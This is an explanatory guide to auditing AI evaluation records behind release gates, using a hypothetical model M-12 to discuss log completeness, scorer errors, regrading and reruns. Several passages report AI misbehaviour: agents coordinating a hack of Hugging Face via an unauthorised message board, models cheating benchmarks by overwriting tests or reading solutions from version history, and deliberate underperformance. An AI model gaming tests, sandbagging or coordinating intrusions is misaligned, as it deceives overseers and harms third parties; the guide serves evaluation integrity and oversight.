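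The mathematics is the same as for reruns, except that here a high score is desired. Each score is partly noise, so the highest of several is on average higher than a single score would be. The size of the difference is disputed, and the paper's own simulation figures conflict. In one place it reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and in another a gain of about 50 points from testing 20.

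Singh and colleagues also ran a small experiment on the leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere or its research lab, and Cohere has models on the leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges.

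LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It argues that the size of the simulated boost came from a variance the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Its own analysis puts the effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. LMArena attributes the gap between the identical copies to statistical noise, because their confidence intervals overlap. It also says that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit private variants, capacity permitting.

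The point about noise doesn't answer the complaint, because the bias comes from picking the best of several noisy scores. LMArena's point about new votes is stronger, because people keep voting after a model's release and their votes gradually correct a score that was high by luck. But a deployment gate reads one frozen record, so a lucky score stays uncorrected.

LMArena also argues that private testing helps providers find their best models, which is a fair defence of testing variants. A developer who trains five variants and releases the least dangerous has acted sensibly, provided the low score isn't just luck. Singh and colleagues recommend permanently publishing every score and setting a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time. If a provider had tested more than 10 models in parallel, LMArena planned to mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had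 come in.

The evaluation record could state how many runs and variants came before the chosen result, and the gate's policy could require one new run of the chosen model on fresh tasks, with no retries. If the model's true rate was 21%, its chance of passing the gate would fall from 80% to 27%.

### How METR measured what was missing

Most developers will not know how complete their logs are, but a 2026 investigation showed how to estimate this. In July, AI agents at OpenAI used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. They started with about 285 transcripts of individual agent runs, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion.

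METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the investigators tested whether that set of transcripts was complete. They took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI traced six of the fifteen with a more detailed search. It then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages about the attack, traced 25% of them, and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of agent activity.

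OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for the message board's name, which brought the total to about 1,300 after accounting for overlaps. The investigators checked another 100 random messages and found the exact action behind 93, the likely agent but not the action for six, and neither for the last one. METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity in the period, but that the transcripts recorded only a bit over 90% of it. Some transcripts ended early, and others had lost activity when an agent's computing environment reset.

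That is a completeness test in Singleton's sense, because it starts from an outside trace and looks for the matching record in the data. It also distinguishes a missing run from a run with missing parts. The first set was poor because OpenAI had selected it by searching for suspicious content, which misses anything the searchers did not think to look for. An auditor who asks a developer for "the relevant logs" could easily receive a similar selection, so it is safer to ask for every log from the evaluation account between two dates.

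### Accounting for every task

Once the auditor has the right run, the last step is to check its tasks. The approved task set should come with a list of 500 identifiers, stored separately from the run. The auditor compares this list with the tasks the run was meant to load, then with the tasks in the log, and finally with the tasks that have a score. At each stage, the auditor lists every missing or unexpected identifier. Comparing totals is not enough, because a run with one task missing and another included twice still has 500 entries.

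UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* lists the fields that an auditor would use to check whether an Inspect evaluation record is complete. The log can include the identifiers of the tasks in the data set, and it records any setting that limited the run to some of them. It also records how many tasks each scorer scored and left unscored. When a run attempts each task several times, the attempts share an identifier but have different "epoch" numbers, so the auditor has to match records on both.

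In Inspect, `total_samples` records the number of tasks planned, not the number that ran. If someone stops a 500-task run early in an orderly way, the field can still show 500. Another field, `logged_samples`, records the number of tasks that the log resolved in such a case. A script should therefore not copy `total_samples` into the evaluation record.

A status of "success" can be misleading too. Inspect's tool for recovering the log of a crashed run marks the tasks that were in progress, by default, so that a later retry runs them again. The operator can instead close them as errors, and if every expected task then has an outcome, the recovered log ends with the status "success". An optional limit blocks this when too many tasks were unfinished, because UK AISI says that a large number usually points to a systemic failure such as a provider outage. The auditor should therefore count the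 errors in a recovered log even if its status is "success".

Developers sometimes have good reason to exclude a task, for example because its answer key is wrong. Inspect lets them mark results as invalid, and stores the time along with any author and reason. But people tend to look hardest at the results they don't like. Suppose a gate blocks models that succeed on too many tasks, and a model's 100 successes out of 500 would stop its release. An engineer reviews only the successes and finds ten flawed tasks. Removing those leaves 90 successes out of 490, or 18.4%, and the model passes the gate. All ten exclusions may be justified, but the failures probably include flawed tasks too. The auditor should ask for the list of exclusions and check whether anyone reviewed the failures in the same way.

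### Forty crashes among the failures

The record for M-12 shows 408 failures and no errors. Suppose the auditor goes through the log and finds that the script recorded 40 crashes as failures, when in fact the test machine had broken down before the model finished. The gate has a limit of five errors, so it would have stopped this run if the script had recorded the crashes as errors.

| Treatment of the 40 crashes | Success rate | Gate |
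|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 92 of 500 = 18.4% | Releases |
| Left out | 92 of 460 = 20.0% | Stops |
| Run again | From 92 of 500 (18.4%) to 132 of 500 (26.4%) | Stops if at least eight succeed |

Counting a crash as a failure is reasonable if the model caused it, for example by deleting a file it needed. If the machine ran out of memory, the attempt is very weak evidence about the model. Leaving the crashes out is also a problem if the crashed tasks are not typical of the rest. Long tasks have more time to crash, and if they are also harder, 20.0% would be too high. It would be too low if the crashes happened mostly when the model had got far enough to put a heavy load on the machine.

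It is better to repair the fault, rerun all 40 tasks and keep every result. If the model succeeds on these tasks at the same 20% rate as on the others, it has about a 56% chance of at least eight successes. The odds of release would then be close to even, although the original record showed a margin of eight tasks.

The auditor should also read the run's error settings. By default, Inspect fails an evaluation at the first task error. Developers can set it never to fail on task errors, or to fail only above a certain number or proportion, and a separate option scores tasks that ended in an error. These options make sense for a run of several days, which a single timeout could otherwise end. But they also allow a run with many crashes to finish and produce a score. If someone changes the settings during a run, Inspect records the changes separately from the launch settings, so the auditor needs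 to see both.

### A log reader that skipped tasks

A count taken from an evaluation log can be too low even when the log contains every task. On 28 October 2026, in version 0.3.286, UK AISI fixed a bug in `read_eval_log_samples()`, an Inspect function that reads the tasks in a log one by one. The function had skipped logged tasks that a component called a sample source added during the evaluation, so a script that used it to count successes would have left out any successes on those tasks.

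The bug wouldn't have affected the invented evaluation if all 500 tasks were in place at the start. It could have mattered a good deal for a test that adds harder tasks when a model does well, because the missing results would have been those about the model's most dangerous abilities.

An earlier fix, in version 0.3.277 on 6 October, dealt with tasks missing from the log itself. If someone interrupted a run just after Inspect had scored a task, the log of the cancelled run could omit that task. The log would still match the evaluation record, so an auditor could find the omission only by checking against the list of approved tasks.

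It therefore helps to count the tasks in two ways. Inspect can print a whole log as plain text, and a short script can count the entries there and compare the total with the usual function's count. Inspect also records the versions of the packages used in a run, so the auditor can check them against the list of known bugs. But a reading error depends on the version installed on the machine that made the evaluation record, which could be older or newer than the one recorded in the log.

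### When the score itself is missing

Version 0.3.286 also raises an error for some truncated logs that had previously been read as empty. A script that read one of these logs as empty would have found no successes and no tasks, so calculating a success rate would have meant dividing zero by zero. Plain Python stops with an error in that case, but JavaScript and some numerical libraries return a special value called "not a number" (NaN). UK AISI warns that evaluation logs may contain NaN values.

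Almost any comparison with NaN returns false, even a test of whether NaN equals itself, so the gate's behavior depends on how its programmer worded the rule. "Block if the score is at least 20%" and "release only if the score is below 20%" are equivalent for real numbers. With NaN, both comparisons are false, so the model gets through under the first rule but is held back under the second. The condition in AWS's abalone tutorial uses the second, safer form.

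Even the safer wording can fail if the missing value is converted before it reaches the gate. Python's standard tools can read NaN from a log, but those built into web browsers cannot, so software often replaces it with `null`, an empty value. The changelog for version 0.3.287 of UK AISI's Inspect lists this conversion in the log viewer. JavaScript treats `null` as zero in a "less than" comparison, so a gate written in JavaScript would treat the missing value as below 20%.

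| Score in the record | "Block if at least 20%" | "Release only if below 20%" |
|---|---|---|
| 18.4% | Releases | Releases |
| 21.4% | Stops | Stops |
| NaN | Releases | Stops |
| `null`, read by JavaScript | Releases | Releases |

Averaging can also hide missing values. If the 40 crashed tasks have no score, the Python library pandas skips them by default and returns 20.0%, while the ordinary mean in NumPy, another library, returns NaN. A script that first fills the gaps with zeros gets 18.4%. The gate can therefore block or release the model based on the same log, depending on a default setting that the developer may never have considered.

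Before comparing a score with the threshold, a gate should check that the score is an ordinary number between 0% and 100% and that the number of tasks matches the policy. The auditor's tests on a copy of the gate should include four faulty records: one without a score, one whose score is NaN, one whose score is `null` and one with no tasks. The gate should reject all four.

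## Testing whether the scores are accurate

Suppose the developer repairs the machine behind M-12's 40 crashes and reruns those tasks, and the model fails all of them. The evaluation record is now complete, with 92 successes and 408 failures, but any of the 500 scores could still be wrong. If eight of the recorded failures were actually successes, scoring them correctly would have stopped the release.

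An auditor can check the marks in four ways, listed here in rising order of cost and, roughly, of strength.

| Test | What the auditor does | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute | Calculates the success rate from the task scores | Wrong totals, filters and averages | Any task with the wrong score |
| Regrade | Marks the stored outputs with an independent scorer | Scorer faults | Faults in the run that produced the outputs |
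| Read transcripts | Follows what the model did, step by step | Broken tools, refusals, impossible tasks, cheating | Anything that left no trace in the transcript |
| Rerun | Runs the tasks again on the same model | Invented or unstable results, effects of the test machines | Faults that both runs share, such as a flawed task |

### Recomputing the success rate

The PCAOB distinguishes recalculation, which checks arithmetic, from reperformance, in which the auditor independently repeats a procedure that the company's staff performed. Recomputing the 18.4% is recalculation and takes a short script. The auditor should write that script from scratch, because reusing the developer's would repeat any mistakes in it. The PCAOB gives effective automation as one reason to test every item instead of a sample, so the auditor can include all 500 scores.

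Errors in averages can be harder to notice than errors in totals. When a run attempts each task several times, Inspect first averages the attempts at each task and then averages across tasks. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations*, a guide to writing evaluations with Inspect, warns that by default the first step covers only the main score, so a custom metric that reads scores from the metadata will be wrong whenever there is more than one attempt per task. M-12's run made one attempt per task, so this error would not have affected it.

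Recomputation takes minutes and catches a bad filter or a wrong denominator, but it accepts every task score as given.

### Regrading stored outputs

Inspect has a command that rescores a finished run without rerunning the model. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* explains that the command reuses the original scorers by default. This would tend to reproduce their mistakes, but the auditor can name a different scorer or grader model instead. The new scores can replace the old ones or be added alongside them. Saving both in a new file lets the auditor list every task on which the two scorers disagree.

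Rescoring a log with Inspect carries a security risk, though. UK AISI's *inspect score* warns that the command runs code named by the log, including its task file and scorers, and uses the model endpoint recorded there. Users should run it only on logs they trust, but an auditor is testing a log that hasn't yet been shown to be trustworthy. Choosing a different scorer avoids importing the task file, but Inspect still uses the log's models unless the auditor overrides them. Without that override, a doctored log could send the grading to a server that returns whatever scores its owner chooses.

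The auditor should work on a copy of the log, on a disposable machine that stores no passwords and can connect only to the chosen grader. It is safer still to use a small, separate program that reads the outputs as plain text and never loads anything referenced in the log.

Regrading also needs a scorer that is independent of the original one, including in the analysis it relies on. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) used one automated grading process for all 1,850 grades. A second language model regraded 207 of them and was more lenient by 0.16 rubric points on average. But both models worked from the same preliminary analysis of the agent's code, so, as the paper acknowledges, this check could not detect errors in that analysis.

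### Which way an error pushes the gate

M-12 faces a capability gate, which opens when the model completes few enough dangerous tasks. A developer may also have a safeguard gate, which opens when the model's protections block enough attacks, say 95% of attempts to extract dangerous help. In the table below, a "success" is a completed dangerous task for the capability gate and a blocked attack for the safeguard gate.

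| Error | Capability gate | Safeguard gate |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer rejects a real success | Towards release | Towards stopping |
| Scorer accepts a false success | Towards stopping | Towards release |
| Model games the test | Towards stopping | Towards release |
| Model saw the tasks in training | Towards stopping | Towards release |
| Tools fail, or time or memory runs out | Towards release | Towards release |

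Most errors affect the two gates in opposite directions. Technical failures are the exception, because an attack that crashes halfway can look like one that the safeguards blocked.

### How many failures to regrade

If a reliable automated scorer exists, the auditor can regrade all 408 failures. Often, though, only a human expert can grade them reliably. At half an hour per transcript, regrading them all would take 204 hours, so the auditor may prefer to have the expert grade a random sample.

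Suppose the failures include exactly eight hidden successes. The chance that a random sample of *n* failures contains none of them is:

P(none found) = C(400, *n*) / C(408, *n*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. This is a case of the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. With *N* failures and *K* hidden successes, the general formula is C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*).

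If eight of the failures are hidden successes, a random sample of 126 has a 5.05% chance of missing them all, and a sample of 127 has a 4.9% chance. So an auditor who regrades 127 random failures and finds no error can rule out eight or more hidden successes at 95% confidence, because a sample would be even more likely to include one if there were more than eight. A sample of 25 would miss all eight about 60% of the time.

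That conclusion holds only if the sample of 127 contains no hidden successes. A plan that tolerates one error needs a sample of 191, and the auditor has to choose the plan before looking at any results. Extending the sample from 127 to 191 after finding one error gives a bad record a second chance to pass, much like repeating an evaluation until it passes. This procedure would clear a record with eight hidden successes about 7.8% of the time.

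The calculation also assumes that the expert never overlooks hidden successes. If the expert recognises only 80% of them, the chance of finding none of the eight doubles to about 10%.

The sample has to be random. An auditor may also check suspicious failures, such as those where the model came close, which is often the quickest way to find a fault. But the PCAOB does not allow auditors to project results from hand-picked items to the whole population. If the auditor checked 40 near-misses and found them all scored correctly, they still could not conclude anything definite about the other 368 failures.

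A wider margin can reduce the work. Had the record shown 20 successes and 480 failures, a sample of 17 failures with no hidden successes would have ruled out the 80 needed to stop the release. Automation can also help. Suppose a secret string proves success on 288 of the failed tasks, and a program searches all 288 transcripts and finds no such string. Any hidden successes must then be among the other 120 failures, and checking 37 of those is enough.

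### Why the scores need a new test each time

An auditor can rely on one test of the gate's comparison until someone changes the code or the threshold. The 500 scores, however, are separate judgements about outputs that did not exist before the run, so one correct score is little evidence that the next is correct. Finding no errors in a sample of M-12's scores is also little evidence that M-13's scores are accurate, even if the scorer's code is identical, because M-13 may solve a task in a way the scorer's programmer did not anticipate.

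Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out in a command-line terminal. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how its makers checked it before release with human review, language models and attempts to cheat, but 28 tasks later needed repair. Of these, 57% had instructions that disagreed with the tests, 43% were affected by a change outside the task, such as in a software package, and 29% had problems with resources or the test environment. Some tasks had more than one defect.

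The researchers then compared 19 agents on the old and repaired versions. Their headline figure is a rise in accuracy of over 10 percentage points, but the typical change was smaller. On their fitted line, an agent that scored 60% before the repairs would score about 64.5% afterwards. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, scored over 7 points above that line, while the two weakest agents lost accuracy. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so the repairs did little for agents that could rarely solve them anyway. In a capability gate, scorer faults could likewise lower a strong model's score more than a weak one's.

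### Tests that reject correct work

The best-documented case of this fault is SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks drawn from real bug reports. A model writes a fix without seeing the tests used to grade it. When OpenAI created the set in 2024, three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and OpenAI kept 500.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on a second audit. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked every problem they flagged. They found material flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

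- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the fix. In one task they import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions, so a correct fix with a different function name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

OpenAI chose tasks that were difficult for a strong model, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole set. But it amounts to 82 flawed tasks, so at least 16% of the 500 are flawed. The audit found these flaws by starting from a model's failures, which suggests where an auditor of M-12 would look first.

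The audit also found an error that makes scores too high. The models OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions, which suggests that this material was in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included details from memory about the software release that had introduced a parameter the tests required. There is no reason to expect the two kinds of error to cancel out.

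OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken too. According to the software vendor Verdent, OpenAI published this audit of 731 public tasks on 8 July 2026 and withdrew its recommendation.

Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark, measured both kinds of scoring error in SWE-bench Pro. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that the company drew 30 tasks at random, ran 10 model configurations on each task three times, and had a language model judge whether each fix worked. SWE-bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of correct fixes and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. Datacurve has a commercial interest in the results, which also depend on how accurate its judge was.

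If M-12's scorer had the same error rates, false successes would affect its count more than rejected successes, because M-12 fails far more often than it succeeds. Correcting only for the rejected successes would raise the count from 92 to 121. To correct for both errors, let *S* be the true number of successes. The scorer would then record 0.76*S* + 0.085(500 − *S*), which equals 92 when *S* ≈ 73, so opening the gate was correct. With these rates, scores are too low for models with more than about 131 true successes and too high for models with fewer. An auditor who finds many rejected successes should therefore check the recorded successes before concluding that the total is too low.

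METR (2026) asked software maintainers to review only fixes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, and they would have rejected many of them. METR assumed that the maintainers would also have rejected any fix that had failed the tests. OpenAI's audit, published two weeks earlier, makes that assumption doubtful.

One precaution that takes little effort is to run a known correct solution to every task through the scorer. If the solution fails, the task or the scorer is broken. Inspect Evals recommends building such a "gold solver" into each evaluation. This check would not have caught the `get_annotation` problem, because the original fix used that name.

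### A checklist for agent evaluations

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) turned problems like these into a checklist for evaluations of AI agents, which act through tools instead of only answering questions (*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*). The checklist separates two conditions. Task validity means a model can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being measured. Outcome validity means the scorer reports a success if and only if the model completed the task.

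Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported results. The researchers also ran experiments to measure some of the errors and used the checklist to repair another benchmark, CVE-Bench.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Counts doing nothing as success when a request is impossible | An agent that does nothing passes 38% of tasks |
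| SWE-Lancer | Lets agents overwrite the test files | An agent can score 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench | Varies the numbers in its test data but not their shape or memory layout | Scores about 31 points too high |
| CVE-Bench | Looks for a `SLEEP` command in the database log, whether or not it ran | Overestimates performance by 32.5% |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Depends on live websites, whose changes broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score 28 points too low |

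Only the OSWorld fault would make a capability gate more likely to allow a release. CVE-Bench is the closest to M-12's evaluation because it tests whether agents can exploit real security holes. Its fault would have made a model look more dangerous than it was.

The τ-bench fault is the most worrying for a safeguard gate. An agent that did nothing scored higher on τ-bench than an agent built on GPT-4o, which passed 35% of the tasks. A safeguard evaluation that counts a success whenever the agent causes no harm will give a perfect score to an agent that crashes at the start.

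### Language models as graders

Another language model usually scores free-text output, and developers tend to report how often it agrees with people. That agreement rate can be misleading for a gate.

*ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, uses a language model to grade 90 of its 100 tasks against short true-or-false criteria. Human annotators regraded a sample of these decisions without seeing the model's verdicts, and reached a consensus on 278 of them. The model agreed with that consensus 90% of the time. The annotators confirmed 186 of its 198 passes (94%) but only 64 of its 80 fails (80%), judging the other 16 to be passes. For M-12, one such error in 51 fails would be enough to reverse the decision. The comparison covered individual criteria, so the error rate for whole tasks could differ.

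*SkillForgeBench* (2026) reports a better grader, which agreed with human judgements on 96% of 941 decisions. That may still not be accurate enough, because a 4% error rate would mean about 20 wrong marks in 500, against a margin of eight, and the result would depend on how many of the 20 were failures. Two runs of this grader disagreed with each other about as often as either disagreed with the human, so some of its errors are probably random. An auditor can easily measure the random part by grading the same outputs twice.

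Inspect Evals notes that ordinary error bars reflect only sampling noise, so they do not reveal a grader whose standards differ from the experts'. When developers use a model grader to compare systems, it advises starting with 50 to 100 human labels and collecting more if the corrected estimate is too imprecise. The 127 failures in M-12's sample would serve this purpose for recorded failures, but the auditor would also need labels for some of the 92 successes.

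Graders seem to do worst when someone is trying to get harmful answers out of a model, which is the situation a safeguard evaluation creates. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several automated safety judges with more than 6,000 human labels and found that their accuracy was close to chance in adversarial tests. Accuracy also varied with the attack and the model attacked, so checking a grader on one model's outputs may not show how accurate it is on another's.

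Many attacks in that study looked more successful than they were because the judges marked harmless answers as harmful. This error would keep a safeguard gate closed. But people labelled only the answers that an initial judge had flagged as harmful, since labelling the rest would have cost too much. The study therefore can't show how many harmful answers that judge missed, which is the kind of error that would open the gate.

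Using several judges helps less than one might expect, because on some types of request the judges were nearly unanimous and still disagreed with the human labels.

### What transcripts reveal

A transcript shows how a model reached the final result that a scorer grades. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks. They then used a language-model tool to search 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks for particular behaviours.

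In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent met at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. The agent might have failed those tasks anyway. But if the same rate applied to M-12's 408 failures, about 163 of them would have involved an obstacle. If the agent could have completed even 5% of those 163 tasks without the obstacle, the release would have been wrong.

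Other transcripts showed that some scores were too high. In eight cases an agent found the answer to its task online, for example in the published data set. The example agent supplied with τ-bench had real test questions in its instructions. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and discarded the results. They checked a sample of the tool's findings by hand, which measures how often it raised false alarms but not how many cases it missed.

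The auditor should also separate inability from refusal when reading M-12's failures. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on industry practice, lists this among the checks that developers make on low scores. If M-12 declined 30 tasks that it could have done, its results reflect its willingness as well as its ability, and an attacker may be able to get around the refusals. Deliberate underperformance is harder to recognise in a transcript than refusal.

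Reading transcripts is also the main way to catch a model that passes a test without doing the task. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) found that advanced models could pass the tests for 323 of 1,968 agent tasks (16%) without doing the tasks.

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, measured how often models cheat without being prompted to. They used language models to judge 3,810 passing transcripts from five benchmarks. A pass counted as a violation only if there was evidence of a concrete trick, intent, and an effect on the grade. On SWE-bench Pro, the most common trick was looking up the official solution in the project's version history.

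Claude Opus 4.7, from Anthropic, had confirmed violations on 24% of 49 matched SWE-bench Pro tasks, and the company's later Claude Fable 5 had them on 73%. The next version, Fable 5.1, had violations on only 4 of 36 tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had none on 96. Luo and colleagues did not give all the models the same access to the network or to version histories, so they present these results as descriptions of particular runs. To validate the automated judges, two of the researchers labelled only 39 transcripts. The judges matched them on all 31 where the two had agreed.

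Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, but Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those. A capability gate would have treated the lower score as lower ability. Cheating makes a model look more capable, so the gate is more likely to block deployment. This may be partly justified, because a model that breaks into the grader's files during a hacking test has shown some skill at hacking.

For a safeguard gate, the recorded successes need this scrutiny most. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a practical setup for evaluations in which an agent tries to improve a score. A separate agent calculates the result on data the first agent cannot see. An auditing agent, which has been tested against human judgement, checks every transcript for gaming.

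AI auditors need checking too. Buchanan and colleagues used them to search Terminal-Bench for defective tasks and compared their findings with the final list of 28 repairs. The auditors found 20 of the 28 (71.4% recall), and their precision of 57.1% implies about 15 false alarms. These figures overstate the auditors' accuracy because the auditors had helped to compile the list. The auditors are useful for deciding which transcripts a person should read first.

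### Rerunning the evaluation

A rerun is the only one of the four tests that produces new evidence about the model. It would reveal a result reported for a run that never happened, or a success rate that depends on one unusual day, but it is bad at finding small recording errors.

If M-12's second run used 500 new tasks, the difference between two accurately reported scores would have a standard deviation of about 12 successes. A second score anywhere from 68 to 116 would be unsurprising, so the second run could not show whether the count of 92 was accurate to within eight.

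Running the same tasks again is more informative, because the auditor can compare the results task by task. If M-12 failed a task in the recorded run but succeeds in all five reruns, the original transcript is worth checking. The auditor should choose the number of reruns in advance and keep every result.

Rerunning an evaluation on different machines can change the score even if nothing else changes. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of computing resources and kept the model, the tasks and the agent software the same (*Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*). The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with unlimited resources than with strict limits, and errors caused by the test machines fell from 5.8% to 0.5% of tasks.

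Providing up to about three times the recommended resources reduced crashes but hardly changed the success rate, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the agent could use approaches that had not been possible before, such as installing large software packages. In a similar test on SWE-bench, with 227 problems and ten attempts at each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

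On M-12's 500 tasks, 6 points would be 30 successes and 1.54 points would be almost eight, which is the whole margin. Other work in 2026 found effects at least as large:

- *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that removing limits on time and memory raised success rates on Terminal-Bench 2 by 5 to 10 points. Most of the gain came from a handful of tasks that kept running out of time.
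- Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of the failed attempts on the repaired Terminal-Bench had hit the time limit. A longer limit closed a 20-point gap between two sets of agent software running the same model, GPT-5.4.

Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed resource allocation and a separate, higher limit, set so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. Terminal-Bench 4.0 was recalibrated this way and has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

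Limiting resources such as memory is sensible when comparing models, but a capability gate is meant to assess how dangerous M-12 could be. An attacker will not keep to the evaluation's memory limit, so the developer should allow at least the resources that a serious attacker would have. The evaluation record should state the limits, and the policy should set a minimum for each.

Moving an evaluation to new machines can also reduce the number of usable tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that the organisation uses only the 484 of the 500 tasks that it has validated on its own systems. An auditor who reruns M-12's evaluation should check that the tasks work on the new machines before comparing the scores.

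### Sampling error in a perfect record

Even if M-12 passes all four tests and every mark in the record is correct, the model's true success rate could be above 20%.

Recording error is the difference between the record and what happened in the run. Sampling error is the difference between the model's success rate in the run and its success rate over all the tasks that the 500 represent. If the tasks are a random draw from a large pool, the standard error of a success rate *p* on *n* tasks is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 18.4% on 500 tasks, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15.0% to 21.8%.

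A model with a true rate of exactly 20% would score 92 or lower about one time in five, and a model with a true rate of 21% would do so about 8% of the time.

Increasing the number of tasks to 2,000 would halve the standard error, but a scorer that misses 8% of successes would still miss 8% of them, so scoring errors have to be fixed separately. As Anthropic points out, the effects of the test machines come on top of sampling error, so a confidence interval calculated from the task count alone is too narrow.

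A gate can allow for sampling error in its rule. If it released only models with 84 successes or fewer, a model with a true rate of 20% would get through about 4% of the time. The gate could send models with 85 to 99 successes for a further run on fresh tasks, with the size of that run fixed in advance. M-12, which had 92 successes, would have been tested again under this rule. The Frontier Model Forum says developers similarly consider whether a score is close enough to a threshold to warrant deeper evaluation.

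## Checking that the result describes the system being released

A record can pass every check so far and still describe a different model from the one being released. Suppose the evaluation team tested M-12 on 2 November, and the training team then spent another week improving its coding before release. Both versions are called M-12. The record of 92 successes in 500 tasks is complete and accurate, but it describes the version from before the extra week of training.

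To check that a result applies to a release candidate, the auditor compares the candidate with the system that was tested, component by component. The weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are the natural place to start because the auditor can compare them exactly.

### Comparing the weights

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single number in the file gives a completely different one. Two different files could share a hash, but nobody knows a practical way to find such a pair for SHA-256. If the tested weights and the release weights have the same hash, the auditor can treat them as identical.

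Different hashes show that something changed, but not whether the change was one altered number or a month of extra training. A common cause is quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely so that the model is cheaper to run. The quantised version can behave differently, so it needs its own evaluation result, even though the developer may regard it as the same model.

The evaluation software should compute the hash from the weights it loads. In M-12's inventory, a script copies the model's name from the launch settings, and a hash copied from those settings would be no more reliable than the name.

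### Comparing everything around the weights

Systems with identical weights can still behave differently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable, the general-access version, has extra safeguards against misuse in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos relaxes some of these for vetted users. The two have the same weight hash but can score differently on benchmarks. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), notes a 5.1-point gap on Terminal-Bench in Anthropic's own results, which arose because the cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

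Safeguards can bring a second model into the system. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes outside tests in which Claude Fable 5 passed some tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, partway through. The switch appeared only in a separate log event, not in the response. The evaluators therefore distinguished tasks that Fable 5 completed alone from those to which Opus 4.8 contributed.

For M-12, the auditor would compare at least these components:

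| Component | What to compare | How a mismatch could mislead the gate |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (standing instructions to the model) | Hash of the full text | Test prompt tells M-12 to give short answers, and the release prompt does not |
| Tools | Definitions, versions and permissions | Release can search the web, but the tested system could not |
| Safety filters | Versions, cutoffs and any fallback model | Filters block tasks that M-12 could have done |
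| Sampling settings | Randomness, reasoning effort and length limits | Release has more room to reason than the tested system |
| Serving software | Software versions, hardware and routing rules | Test ran on a faulty server |

The right configuration to test depends on what the gate decides. Anthropic evaluates Mythos to measure underlying capability and Fable to measure what ordinary users get. M-12's gate decides whether the model may ship without extra safeguards, so the test has to run without them. If filters had blocked 30 of the 500 tasks, they would account for part of the low score, but the gate would still count that score in favor of releasing the model without them.

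### Names and version labels

In April 2025, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced the Llama 4 models and advertised a score of 1417 on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard for one of them, Maverick. The announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was not the version people could download. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's reply that Meta should have made it clearer that this model was customised to optimise for human preference. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental model gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, which suggests that Meta had tuned it for the leaderboard.

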